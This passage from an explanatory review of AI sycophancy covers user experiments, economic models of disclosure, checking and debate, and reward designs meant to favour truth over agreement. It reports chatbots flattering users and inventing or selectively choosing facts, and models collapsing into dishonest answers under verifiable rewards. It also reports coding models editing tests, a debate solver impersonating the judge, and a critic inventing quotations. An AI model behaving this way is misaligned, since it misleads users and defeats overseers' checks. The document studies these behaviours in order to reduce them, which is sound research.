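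Participants who saw confirming triples became only slightly more confident. The larger problem was that they didn't come to doubt their guesses. Most people who saw random triples also failed to find the rule, but they learned that their guess was probably wrong. Some of the comparisons are shaky, because the difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting triples was not statistically significant, and 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. The task was also abstract, with little at stake. Nobody told participants how the chatbot chose its triples, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning would help.

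### When the user knows, and when the facts are true

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled both a warning and a ban on false claims. They use "delusional spiralling" to mean that users become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs over long chatbot conversations, and they cite a count of almost 300 documented cases.

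In Chandra and colleagues' model, a claim is either true or false, and the user starts out giving each possibility a 50% chance. In each round, the user states an opinion, choosing it with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then privately sees two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth. With probability π it flatters the user by reporting whatever best supports the opinion just stated, even if it has to invent the fact. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. The chatbot isn't trying to convince the user of anything in particular. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

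Users who assumed the chatbot was impartial were significantly more likely to reach that point even when only one reply in ten was flattering. When every reply was flattering (π = 1), half of them did. Once these users lean toward the falsehood, they state it more often, and the chatbot then gives them more support for it.

Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduced the danger but did not remove it. At least one of the two facts is misleading 64% of the time, so a flatterer can usually find a true fact to support a false opinion. The unsuspecting user assumes that misleading facts turn up only 40% of the time. The table gives the chance that this user becomes 99% sure of the falsehood in a conversation with no time limit, calculated from the model's rules. The rates within 100 rounds would be somewhat lower.

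| Share of flattering replies | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Half | 31% | 6% |
| All | 50% | 15% |

Selection becomes especially dangerous when more than about 42% of replies flatter, because a user already convinced of the falsehood will then hear more true facts that support it than contradict it.

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter but not how often, and who learns about the chatbot and the claim together. With a heavy flatterer, this user soon detected the flattery, discounted the replies, and stayed near 50% confidence in the claim, like the listener in the silence view. Moderate flattery was harder to detect. When 10% to 50% of replies were flattering, users became certain of the falsehood more often than with an impartial chatbot. The rate declined at 60% and above.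 A chatbot limited to true facts misled these informed users more than one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selective truth leaves fewer statistical traces.

The paper compares this result to Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who wins extra convictions even though the judge knows the prosecutor's method. But the remaining risk is small. If a user's picture of the chatbot is correct, the beliefs they hold with at least 99% confidence are right at least 99% of the time. The chance of catastrophic error, in which the user becomes that sure of something false, therefore can't exceed about 1% when averaged over the flattery rates the user considers possible. Knowing the rule removes most of the danger in this model, so it matters a lot whether real people know it and act on it.

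Chandra and colleagues report evidence that people who notice flattery don't always correct for it. Chat transcripts show that two men whose delusional spirals became well known had come to suspect their chatbots of flattery, but both continued. In several studies they review, some people who noticed flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted or even welcomed it.

### Ordinary advice on ordinary decisions

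The largest experiment on actual choices, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), had more favourable results. It gave each of 1,510 American adults ten of 30 decision problems, most with money at stake, such as investing savings, sharing money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and forecasting a company's earnings. For each problem, participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2). The chatbot had either ordinary instructions or the same instructions plus one to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

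The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, as 62% of the arguments it raised favoured the participant's leaning, but talking to it still moved people away from that leaning. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, roughly a fifth. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 problems. Only one problem, how much to pay for coffee, had even marginal evidence of a widening.

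This surprised the profession. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

On problems with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. It also made people more certain of their choices, by 0.14 standard deviations on these problems and 0.12 on those that depended on personal preference. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot informed people more than it flattered them. If 62% of arguments support a person's leaning, the other 38% are the ones the person is most likely to have overlooked. They also suggest that users may know how to correct for flattery, much as employers discount high marks when everybody gets them.

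The more sycophantic chatbot offers a partial test of that suggestion. Supporting arguments rose to 77% of the total, and the narrowing effect nearly disappeared, falling to a statistically insignificant 0.03. People may still not have taken the extra flattery at face value, because a chatbot that leaves out opposing arguments gives even someone who fully discounts flattery less reason to change their mind. The results on certainty are better evidence. The more sycophantic chatbot raised people's certainty by more than the ordinary one did and reduced their errors by less, although the difference in errors was not always significant. A listener who discounted the added agreement would have no reason to become more certain. Participants who named flattery as a major concern about AI also responded much like everyone else.

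To check whether the ordinary chatbot was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot, and all were less one-sided than the more sycophantic version. One-sidedness showed no significant upward trend among models released since 2024. The comparison used only the first reply to each message, so it can't show how the models behave once a user pushes back.

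Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

### Quarrels with other people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied quarrels, in which people are often emotionally invested and agreeing with the user also means taking a side against someone else. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

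They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel of this kind and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. All participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The table shows the differences in ratings between people who received support and people who received criticism.

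| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply's style also varied | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply's supposed author also varied | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The percentages compare average ratings, so a 10% fall in willingness to repair means that the average rating was about half a point lower, not that one person in ten decided against apologising. The letters participants wrote to the other person are easier to interpret. In them, 75% of the participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

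People also trusted the supportive chatbot more. In the live conversations, they rated its competence 8% higher, its integrity 9% higher, and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. This doesn't contradict Conlon and Schwardmann, whose participants compared a mildly agreeable chatbot with a very agreeable one. Here, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite (preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*).

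That contrast is the study's main weakness as evidence about flattery. No group decided without advice or received a balanced reply, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann included a group without a chatbot but did not study quarrels, and they accept that flattery may do more damage where a person's self-image is at stake.

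The most relevant evidence on discounting comes from an experiment in which Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, by about half a point for competence and a full point for integrity, but there was no significant difference in how far the reply swayed the two groups. A rational listener gives less weight to a source they trust less. Flattery did have a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser more objective, but participants in the live study were about as likely to describe the flattering chatbot as objective as they were the critical one.

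### What users notice and do

Some users outside the laboratory do check whether a model is flattering them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, all written in the second half of 2025. Many users recognised flattery from stock phrases of praise. Others compared the answers with those of another model, a search engine or a book. Some reworded a question and noticed that the answer changed.

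One user, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, deliberately proposed weak business ideas and found that it endorsed them too. Even one such test can be informative. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that a model praises 10% of bad plans or all of them. If the model praises one plan the user knows is bad, the probability that it praises all of them rises from 50% to 91%. But the user must be able to recognise a bad plan, so the people who most need advice are the least able to use this test.

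Users who noticed flattery tried several remedies. Some told the model to challenge them or play a critical role. Some asked neutral questions that didn't reveal which answer they hoped for, as Prendergast's boss would by keeping quiet. Others switched to a different model or stopped asking for personal advice. One reported skimming past the compliments to the content. This avoids the praise but doesn't correct for the selection of facts, because the remaining facts may all be true and still favour the user's opinion.

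Some users didn't want a correction and valued affirmation during a crisis or when they had nobody else to talk to. For them, the reply may matter more as comfort than as information. By a rough count of emotional words, positive discussion was about as common as negative. The study can't show how common any of these habits are among ordinary users, because people who discuss flattery online have already noticed it.

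### Limiting the weight of extreme advice

A user who suspects a model of flattery still has to decide how much to believe it. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) work out the safest policy for someone who knows the probability α that an adviser is honest, but not what it does otherwise. They assume that a dishonest adviser tries to do as much harm as possible. The safest policy is to accept reports at face value within a *trust region* and to treat any report outside that region as if it were on the edge.

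For a true-or-false question, an adviser that is honest at most half the time deserves no weight, because a hostile adviser could cancel out everything the honest one conveys. Above one half, the region is a range of probabilities around the user's prior. Suppose the prior is 50%, an honest adviser's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the user wants to minimise squared error. Dworczak and Smolin's equations then give these regions:

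| Probability that the adviser is honest | Reports to take at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% | none |
| 80% | 33% to 67% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If an adviser is honest nine times in ten and hostile otherwise, the user should treat a report of 95% as 76%. Honest reports that extreme are rare, and a hostile adviser would send them constantly if the user believed them. The user can take moderate reports at face value, whereas the biased speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model can never convey exact values.

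A listener who has only two possible actions and no information of their own should usually trust all of the advice or none of it. The cautious user loses three times as much on an unsound plan as they gain on a sound one. If honest estimates are again spread evenly, this user should follow the advice only if the model is honest more than 90% of the time. The threshold can be lower when a question has many possible answers. If an honest adviser would know which of ten possibilities is true, the advice can be useful even if the adviser is honest only slightly more than 10% of the time.

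These rules are too severe for ordinary flattery, which is known to make reports too favorable. Limiting extreme reports in both directions would discard strong warnings, and warnings were the claims that stayed reliable in the shopping experiment. A user who knows only that a model flatters should limit the good news and take the bad news seriously. The symmetrical rule is better suited to a model whose faults are unknown.

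### How much discounting it takes to silence a model

Crawford and Sobel's argument depends on how much of an exaggeration listeners remove. Suppose approval is highest when readers overrate a plan by b, and readers subtract only a fraction k of the usual exaggeration. A policy that adds e to every score then raises their estimates by (1 − k)e, so approval is highest at

e = b / (1 − k)

If readers correct fully, k, the share of the exaggeration they remove, is 1, and no amount of exaggeration is enough. If they correct only partially, the escalation stops. With b = 0.12 and k = 0.5, scores are 0.24 too high. Roughly the best quarter of plans share the top score, and readers can still tell the rest apart, though they overrate them by 0.12. With the same b, every plan would receive the top score only if readers removed at least 88% of the exaggeration.

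None of these experiments measured k, but it appears to be well below that figure for people who haven't been warned. They grew more confident after seeing examples that fitted their guesses, and they followed an AI's verdict on a quarrel about as readily as a person's, even though they trusted it less. Real listeners are therefore closer to the credulous reader in the cheap-talk and persuasion models than to the fully informed one. But they are not wholly passive, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants changed their choices when a chatbot mentioned arguments against those choices. At this level of scepticism, a model's statements are more likely to stay informative but mislead people about degree than to become meaningless. The value of k could differ widely between raters, whose k determines how much the model learns to exaggerate, and users, whose k determines how much of the exaggeration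 they believe.

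## Whether checking claims restores information

Users who can't tell how much a review exaggerates can still check some of its claims. If training penalises the model when a claim fails a check, checking may also change what the model claims.

Suppose a pleasing claim earns a speaker *a*, true or not. A checker catches a false claim with probability *q*, and each false claim it catches costs the speaker *c*. A false claim then earns a − qc on average, compared with zero for an honest but unwelcome answer. A speaker who optimises fully tells the truth only if

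qc > a

If a = 1 and c = 4, for example, the checker must catch more than a quarter of false claims. The penalty matters as much as the catch rate. If a caught speaker loses only the approval the claim had earned, c equals a, and false claims still gain approval on average unless the checker catches all of them.

A model trained with the idealised RLHF formula would respond less abruptly. The invented model starts out answering "yes" to 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and its bonus for "yes" times β equals 2. In the table, it also receives a penalty of four times the bonus whenever a checker catches a false "yes".

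| False claims caught | Yes to true claims | Yes to false claims | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 45% | 0.31 bits |
| One in eight | 99% | 23% | 0.52 bits |
| One in four | 99% | 10% | 0.70 bits |
| One in two | 99% | 1% | 0.89 bits |

Catching one false claim in eight, half the rate the threshold requires, almost restores the 0.53 bits the model conveyed before training. But the penalty has to be included in the training reward. If users catch false claims and developers never hear about it, c is effectively zero in training.

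### Proof, and what silence implies

Checking is most powerful when the speaker can prove its claims. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who can conceal facts about a product or describe them vaguely, but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is as bad as it could be, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant. Economists call this result *unravelling*. Grossman published essentially the same argument that year.

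Suppose a model reviewing a business plan has a verified figure for customer retention, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If the model quoted only figures above 90%, a user who saw no figure would estimate 45%, so the model would do better to quote a figure of 60% than to leave it out. Once the model quotes everything above 45%, a user who sees no figure would estimate 22.5%, so figures between 22.5% and 45% are worth quoting too. This continues until a user who sees no figure can only conclude that retention is 0%.

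In a one-dimensional cheap-talk model, a salesman who only wants to sell can't tell the buyer anything useful. If he can prove his claims, he reveals everything, however large the gap between approval and truth.

However, Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something, whereas users of a language model usually can't tell whether it found a retention figure. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. He argued that a manager may have nothing to report and no way to prove it, which gives managers with bad news an excuse for silence.

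Let p be the probability that the speaker has no evidence. The speaker discloses only figures above a threshold T, where disclosure and silence leave the listener with the same estimate. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, derives the general equation for T. When every figure from 0 to 1 is equally likely, it reduces to

T = √p / (1 + √p)

If the model lacks a figure a quarter of the time, T is one third, so the model hides the worst third of the figures it does have. Even if it lacks a figure only 1% of the time, it hides the worst 9%. The model can also hide bad figures when users aren't suspicious enough. If it always has a figure, but users who see none lower their estimate only halfway from the average to the correct value, it again hides the worst third.

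The speaker proves the good news and leaves out the bad, so warnings about terrible plans are the first to be lost, unlike in Crawford and Sobel's model. Checking a model's statements therefore needs to be combined with some check on what it omits.

Omission is easier when the reader can take in only a few facts. Milgrom also considers a buyer with this limit, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable facts. Suppose a plan's quality is the average of ten facts, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a review has room for three. The review truthfully reports the highest three, which are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A trusting reader estimates the plan's quality at 0.8. A reader who understands the selection knows that the other seven facts are below 0.7 and average about 0.35, and so estimates 0.485.

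Smith notes that real managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour.

### When the listener can check only one thing

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) asked how much a listener gains from a single check when the speaker always wants a yes and faces no penalty for lying. In one of their examples, a request depends on two qualities, which could be a plan's team and market. Each quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the plan is sound if the two values add up to at least 1.

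A user who guesses is wrong half the time. If the user checks the team and launches if it is above one half, the error rate falls to one in four. If the user instead lets the model choose which quality to check, and launches only if that quality turns out to be above two thirds, the error rate falls to one in six. No other rule with a single check has a lower error rate.

The model benefits whenever a plan launches, but it also gains by directing the user to the plan's stronger side, so the user can learn from its choice which side is stronger. The remaining errors occur with unsound plans that have one excellent quality and one terrible one, and with sound plans in which nothing stands out.

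Sometimes the user should choose at random which claim to check. If a plan has three features, each equally likely to be good or bad, and needs at least two good ones, the best rule is to have the model name two good features and check one of them at random. This rule is wrong 3 times in 16, while any rule without randomness is wrong at least 4 times in 16.

Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that with two features, the best rule errs at most a third of the time. If fewer than a third of plans are sound, the user can reject them all. Otherwise, the user can have the model describe both features and check one description at random. This never rejects a sound plan, and if the model falsely describes an unsound plan, the check catches it at least half the time.

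The model still describes every plan as sound, and the check filters these descriptions without deterring false ones. A single check is therefore useful even to a user who has no influence on training.

### Rewards that a program can compute

In training on verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies cases where the program can check only one of two possible answers. In one task, a model decides whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, which the program can test. Tests can't prove a function correct, so the model receives a fixed reward b for answering "correct", even when the function has a bug. It receives a reward r for a valid failing input.

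Let p be the share of the model's failing inputs that work. On a buggy function, the honest answer pays more on average if

pr / b > 1

This resembles the condition qc > a, because in both cases what the checker controls must be worth more than the guaranteed reward for a claim the checker can't test.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained small models in seven conditions that included logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if, at the end, the model gave the honest answer at most 20% of the time. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. In six of the conditions, they found a ratio below 1 at which every run with a working checker collapsed.

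Near the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. At a ratio of 0.95 on one set of logic puzzles, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as more of the model's honest attempts passed the check. The researchers repeated these runs but rewarded honest attempts at random, at the checker's initial average rate. Honesty collapsed every time because better attempts were no more likely to be rewarded.

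The collapsed models still represented the truth internally. Before training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the internal activity of a logic-puzzle model. After honesty collapsed, the classifier still ranked a true case above a false one in 92% to 99% of pairs. The shopping assistant showed a similar gap between belief and claim, but human-style approval caused that gap, while the logic-puzzle model's gap came from a program that rewarded an answer without checking it.

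Larger rewards for checkable answers also made the two code models worse at recognising correct code. At a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. The reward for finding bugs had led them to report bugs in functions that had none.

Honesty on checked tasks may not carry over to unchecked ones. Training OLMo 3 with verifiable rewards made it echo users' opinions more often, and o3's capabilities-focused training made it side more strongly with the grader. In Wen and colleagues' study, even the true reward didn't improve the model's arguments on the question task.

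Checkers also have gaps that a model can learn to exploit during training. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that coding models often find ways to cheat, such as editing the tests, even when the training set-up is only slightly faulty. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites research by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which exploiting a reward in this way led to broader misalignment. A faulty checker could therefore make a model less trustworthy even on questions the checker never covered.

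### Debate between models

Debate is meant for answers that no program can test. One model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge (a person or a weaker model) picks the winner. The judge doesn't have to work through the whole answer, because the models draw attention to the step they disagree on. Hörner and Onuchic's judge gained nothing from making two speakers debate, but those speakers had no evidence to show. Debate is useful when an objection points to something the judge can inspect.

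*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that debate can in theory certify the answers to all problems in a broad class called PSPACE, if longer problems can have more rounds. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But the paper also argues that research on debate should centre on learning, since a certifiable answer is of little use if training doesn't lead models to it.

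Kenton and colleagues trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. One copy of the model wrote a solution and another criticised it. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

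| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The difference in accuracy was small at the peak but grew with further training. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak.

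The critic's incentives were no better than the salesman's, because it was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct. Late in training, it rarely agreed that a solution was correct, even when instructed to confirm correct work. An objection alone was therefore almost no evidence of a mistake. Any information was in the details of the objection, which the judge could check against the solution.

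This is also where debate fails most easily. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues consider this kind of exploitation the likely default, and they prevented it by limiting critiques to 150 words. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them, although letting the solver reply recovered part of the loss.

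People seem to benefit from debate too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements and answered questions, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

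A judge who is right 57.6% of the time still provides little information. If the errors are symmetrical, each verdict gives less than 0.02 bits about which statement is true. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Results with AI judges were mixed. For instance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

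*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone reading a single model's advice is in the same position as the participants who heard only one side. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that hearing one side made AI judges agree more with the answer, whether or not it was right. In three of its comparisons, adding an opponent cut judges' acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often they rejected right ones. But debate helped only if the critic was better at spotting errors than the judge was alone.

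A critic can also find a real flaw and still lose. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) stresses that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it.

### Training a model to be easy to check

Prover–verifier training is meant to make the answer itself easier to judge. A *prover* writes solutions, and a weaker *verifier* learns to tell which are correct. In some rounds, the prover must instead write a convincing wrong solution, which exposes weaknesses that the verifier then learns to correct.

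Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, define a checkable prover by two conditions. The verifier accepts every correct solution the prover gives (*completeness*), and no argument can make it accept a wrong answer (*soundness*). With a verifier that met both conditions, the user would know for certain whether an answer was right. Training can only approximate soundness, because it tests the verifier only against the misleading arguments the prover finds.

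The main drawback of training a model to write checkable solutions is lower accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained this way solved 60% of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee found a larger gap with Llama-2-7b, 22.3% compared with 57.0%. They then trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. This raised accuracy to 56.9%, almost matching the model trained only to be correct.

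The study didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The verifier also learned from problems with known answers, so the method needs a reliable source of correct answers during training, even if users don't need one later.

### Claims that nobody can check

Each of these methods leaves some claims unchecked, such as a review's overall verdict, and approval still determines what the model learns to say about those. The experiment on code shows how the problem could get worse, because when honest answers that could be checked earned too little reward, the models switched to the answer the program couldn't test. A developer who penalised false figures but let raters reward the overall verdict might similarly teach the model to flatter in the verdict instead of in the figures.

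Checking part of a question can make it harder to communicate about the rest. Suppose a plan's quality is the average of two parts, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the user can check only one of them. Checking it leaves a range of 0.5 open. In Crawford and Sobel's analysis, communication ends when the bias reaches a quarter of the open range, which is 1/8 here. A bias of 1/8 could therefore make the model's verdict on the unchecked part uninformative, even though the same bias would leave some information in a verdict on a question with the full range from 0 to 1 open. The user still gains overall, because the check alone halves the squared error.

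The catch rate may not stay high either. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that trusting AI without checking can be sensible for each user but lower standards for everyone. Suppose acting on a false claim is ten times as bad for the user as the effort of checking it. Checking is then worthwhile only when more than a tenth of pleasing claims are false. A speaker who adapts to users could keep the share of false claims at about a tenth, because if it fell much lower, users would stop checking and false claims would benefit the speaker again.

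The objection is weaker for some subjects than for others. Forecasts can be checked once the outcome is known, and developers could base rewards on that outcome. In matters of taste, such as what to name a cat, there may be no fact for the model to hide. Advice usually combines checkable facts with a judgement about how much each one matters. Glazer and Rubinstein's result suggests that checking even one well-chosen fact can prevent many mistakes.

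The judgement itself is the hardest part to check. Debate might help, but Kenton and colleagues tested it only on mathematics. They warn that when a question has no objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery. They consider the most important open question to be whether debate's benefits carry over to such cases.

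## Reward designs that favour truth over agreement

When no program can check a claim, developers can still change how they reward it. Some changes offset the incentive to seek approval by adding a penalty for agreement about as large as the reward agreement brings. This fails if the designer misjudges the size of that reward. Other changes remove approval from the reward altogether, but then the designer needs another way to score the answer.

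### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops RLHF from making a model agree more often with false claims. Whenever the user's claim is false, the designer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer. As before, let M₁ be the average of e^(β × reward) over the original model's agreeing answers, and M₀ the same average over its correcting answers. The penalty is then

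λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(M₁/M₀)}

If training would not have increased agreement, M₁ is no larger than M₀ and the penalty is zero. In the earlier example, agreeing answers scored one point more than correcting ones, and training with β = 1 raised agreement from 20% to 40%. The formula gives a penalty of one point, which returns agreement to 20%.

"Smallest" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced. That divergence has two parts, one for the split between agreeing and correcting answers and one for changes within each group. Only the split has to change, and a uniform penalty on agreeing answers restores it without changing the odds within each group. For example, if raters' preferences had made a tactful correction three times as likely as a blunt one, that ratio stays the same.

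The right penalty depends on the prompt and on how strongly training optimizes for reward, measured by β. In the earlier case where raters mildly preferred most agreeing answers but strongly disliked the fawning ones, the right penalty is zero for β below about 0.1, 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.38 at β = 4. Because a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, Shapira and colleagues propose a single one that keeps average agreement from rising. Agreement can still rise on some prompts while falling on others. Suppose the original model agrees 20% of the time, but agreement earns two extra points on half the prompts and nothing extra on the rest. With β = 1, a shared penalty of about 1.3 keeps the average at 20%, with 34% agreement on the first half and 6% on the second.

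The designer must also know which of the users' claims are false. The hypothetical model that answers "yes" to 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones shows how much this matters. In the table, the raters' bonus for "yes" and the penalties are both multiplied by β, which makes the bonus 2.

| Penalty for "yes" | Yes to true claims | Yes to false claims | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 45% | 0.31 bits |
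| 2, on false claims only | 99% | 10% | 0.70 bits |
| 2, on all claims | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 4, on all claims | 55% | 1% | 0.31 bits |

A designer who can't tell true claims from false ones can at best use a penalty on agreement to recover the information the model conveyed before training. Doubling that penalty makes the model disagree so often that its answers carry no more information than those of a model trained for approval.

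The penalty has a simple interpretation in Crawford and Sobel's model. Expanding the biased speaker's payoff gives

−(a − θ − b)² = −(a − θ)² + 2b(a − θ) − b²

The bias therefore works like a bonus of 2b for each unit by which the speaker raises the reader's estimate, a. Subtracting 2b × a from the reward cancels it, and full honesty becomes an equilibrium at any b. Correcting for a rough estimate of the bias still helps. If b is 0.12 and the designer corrects for only 0.08, the remaining bias of 0.04 leaves a squared error 16% as large as with no message. Without the correction, the figure is 42%.

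This works because those raters' approval partly depends on the truth. If raters always prefer the higher claim, cancelling that preference makes the reward the same for every answer. Training then favours neither flattery nor accuracy, and the model's statements remain as informative as they were before. For the same reason, the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive doesn't reduce the agreement that Yao and colleagues found in models before any preference training.

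### Detecting agreement

To apply the penalty, the designer needs a detector for agreement. Papadatos and Freedman had already tested one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, on answers labelled sycophantic or not. They then scaled the probe's score so that, across answers to the same prompt, it typically varied three quarters as much as the reward, and subtracted the scaled score from the reward.

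For their test, the researchers asked a model to comment on 300 poems. In some prompts the user claimed to like the poem, in others to dislike it, and in the rest the user gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged which comments were most positive. The researchers measured how much more often the comments became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. For each prompt they generated up to 32 comments and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more comments made the model follow the user's opinion more with the ordinary reward and less with the penalised reward.

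This measure doesn't distinguish an honest critic from an uninformative one. A model that praised every poem equally would score perfectly, because its comments wouldn't depend on what the user had claimed to like. The test also did little to expose flaws in the probe. A comment that flattered the user without triggering the probe would have to appear by chance among 32 attempts, whereas reinforcement learning would make such comments more common each time they earned a high reward. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle.

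Shapira and colleagues consider detecting agreement reliably during training the main difficulty, because people often imply their views and a model can endorse a view through selective framing. If a detector flagged "great plan" but missed a one-sided list of true facts, the list would still be fully rewarded. Training could then replace open praise with selected facts, which did more harm to wary users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. Shapira and colleagues' own correction remains theoretical, and they leave open whether it preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder penalty.

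### Changing who rates the answer

A designer who can't measure the bias toward agreement may still be able to collect ratings that contain less of it. If Shapira and colleagues are right that people who write prompts reward agreement more because they hold the mistaken belief themselves, having other people rate the answers would help. How much it helps depends on how many of those raters share the mistake.

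Suppose a prompt contains a false belief, and raters choose between an answer that agrees with it and one that corrects it. Raters who share the belief pick the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and raters who don't pick it 35% of the time out of kindness. If the prompt authors, who hold the belief, rate the answers, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons. If strangers rate them and 30% of the strangers share the belief, it wins 48.5%, so the reward slightly favours the correction. If 60% share the belief, the agreeing answer wins 62%. With these numbers, independent raters reverse the bias only when fewer than a third of them share the belief.

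Having someone other than the prompt's author rate the answers should help most with private misjudgements, such as a founder's faith in their own plan, and least with popular misconceptions. The designer only has to know who wrote each prompt. Independent raters have less reason to reward agreement, but they may still favour kind answers. The method can't improve thumbs-up ratings inside an application, because the person rating the answer is nearly always the person who asked.

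Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the conjecture, and the Chatbot Arena comparisons are only indirect evidence for it. A proper test would have authors and strangers rate the same pairs of answers and then train a model on each set of ratings.

### Rating after the outcome

People who write their own prompts eventually learn how the model's advice turned out, unlike strangers who rate the same answers, but in ordinary RLHF they rate the advice before finding out. An immediate rating depends on what the rater expects to happen, and the model's answer can raise those expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore showed raters the consequences before asking for ratings.

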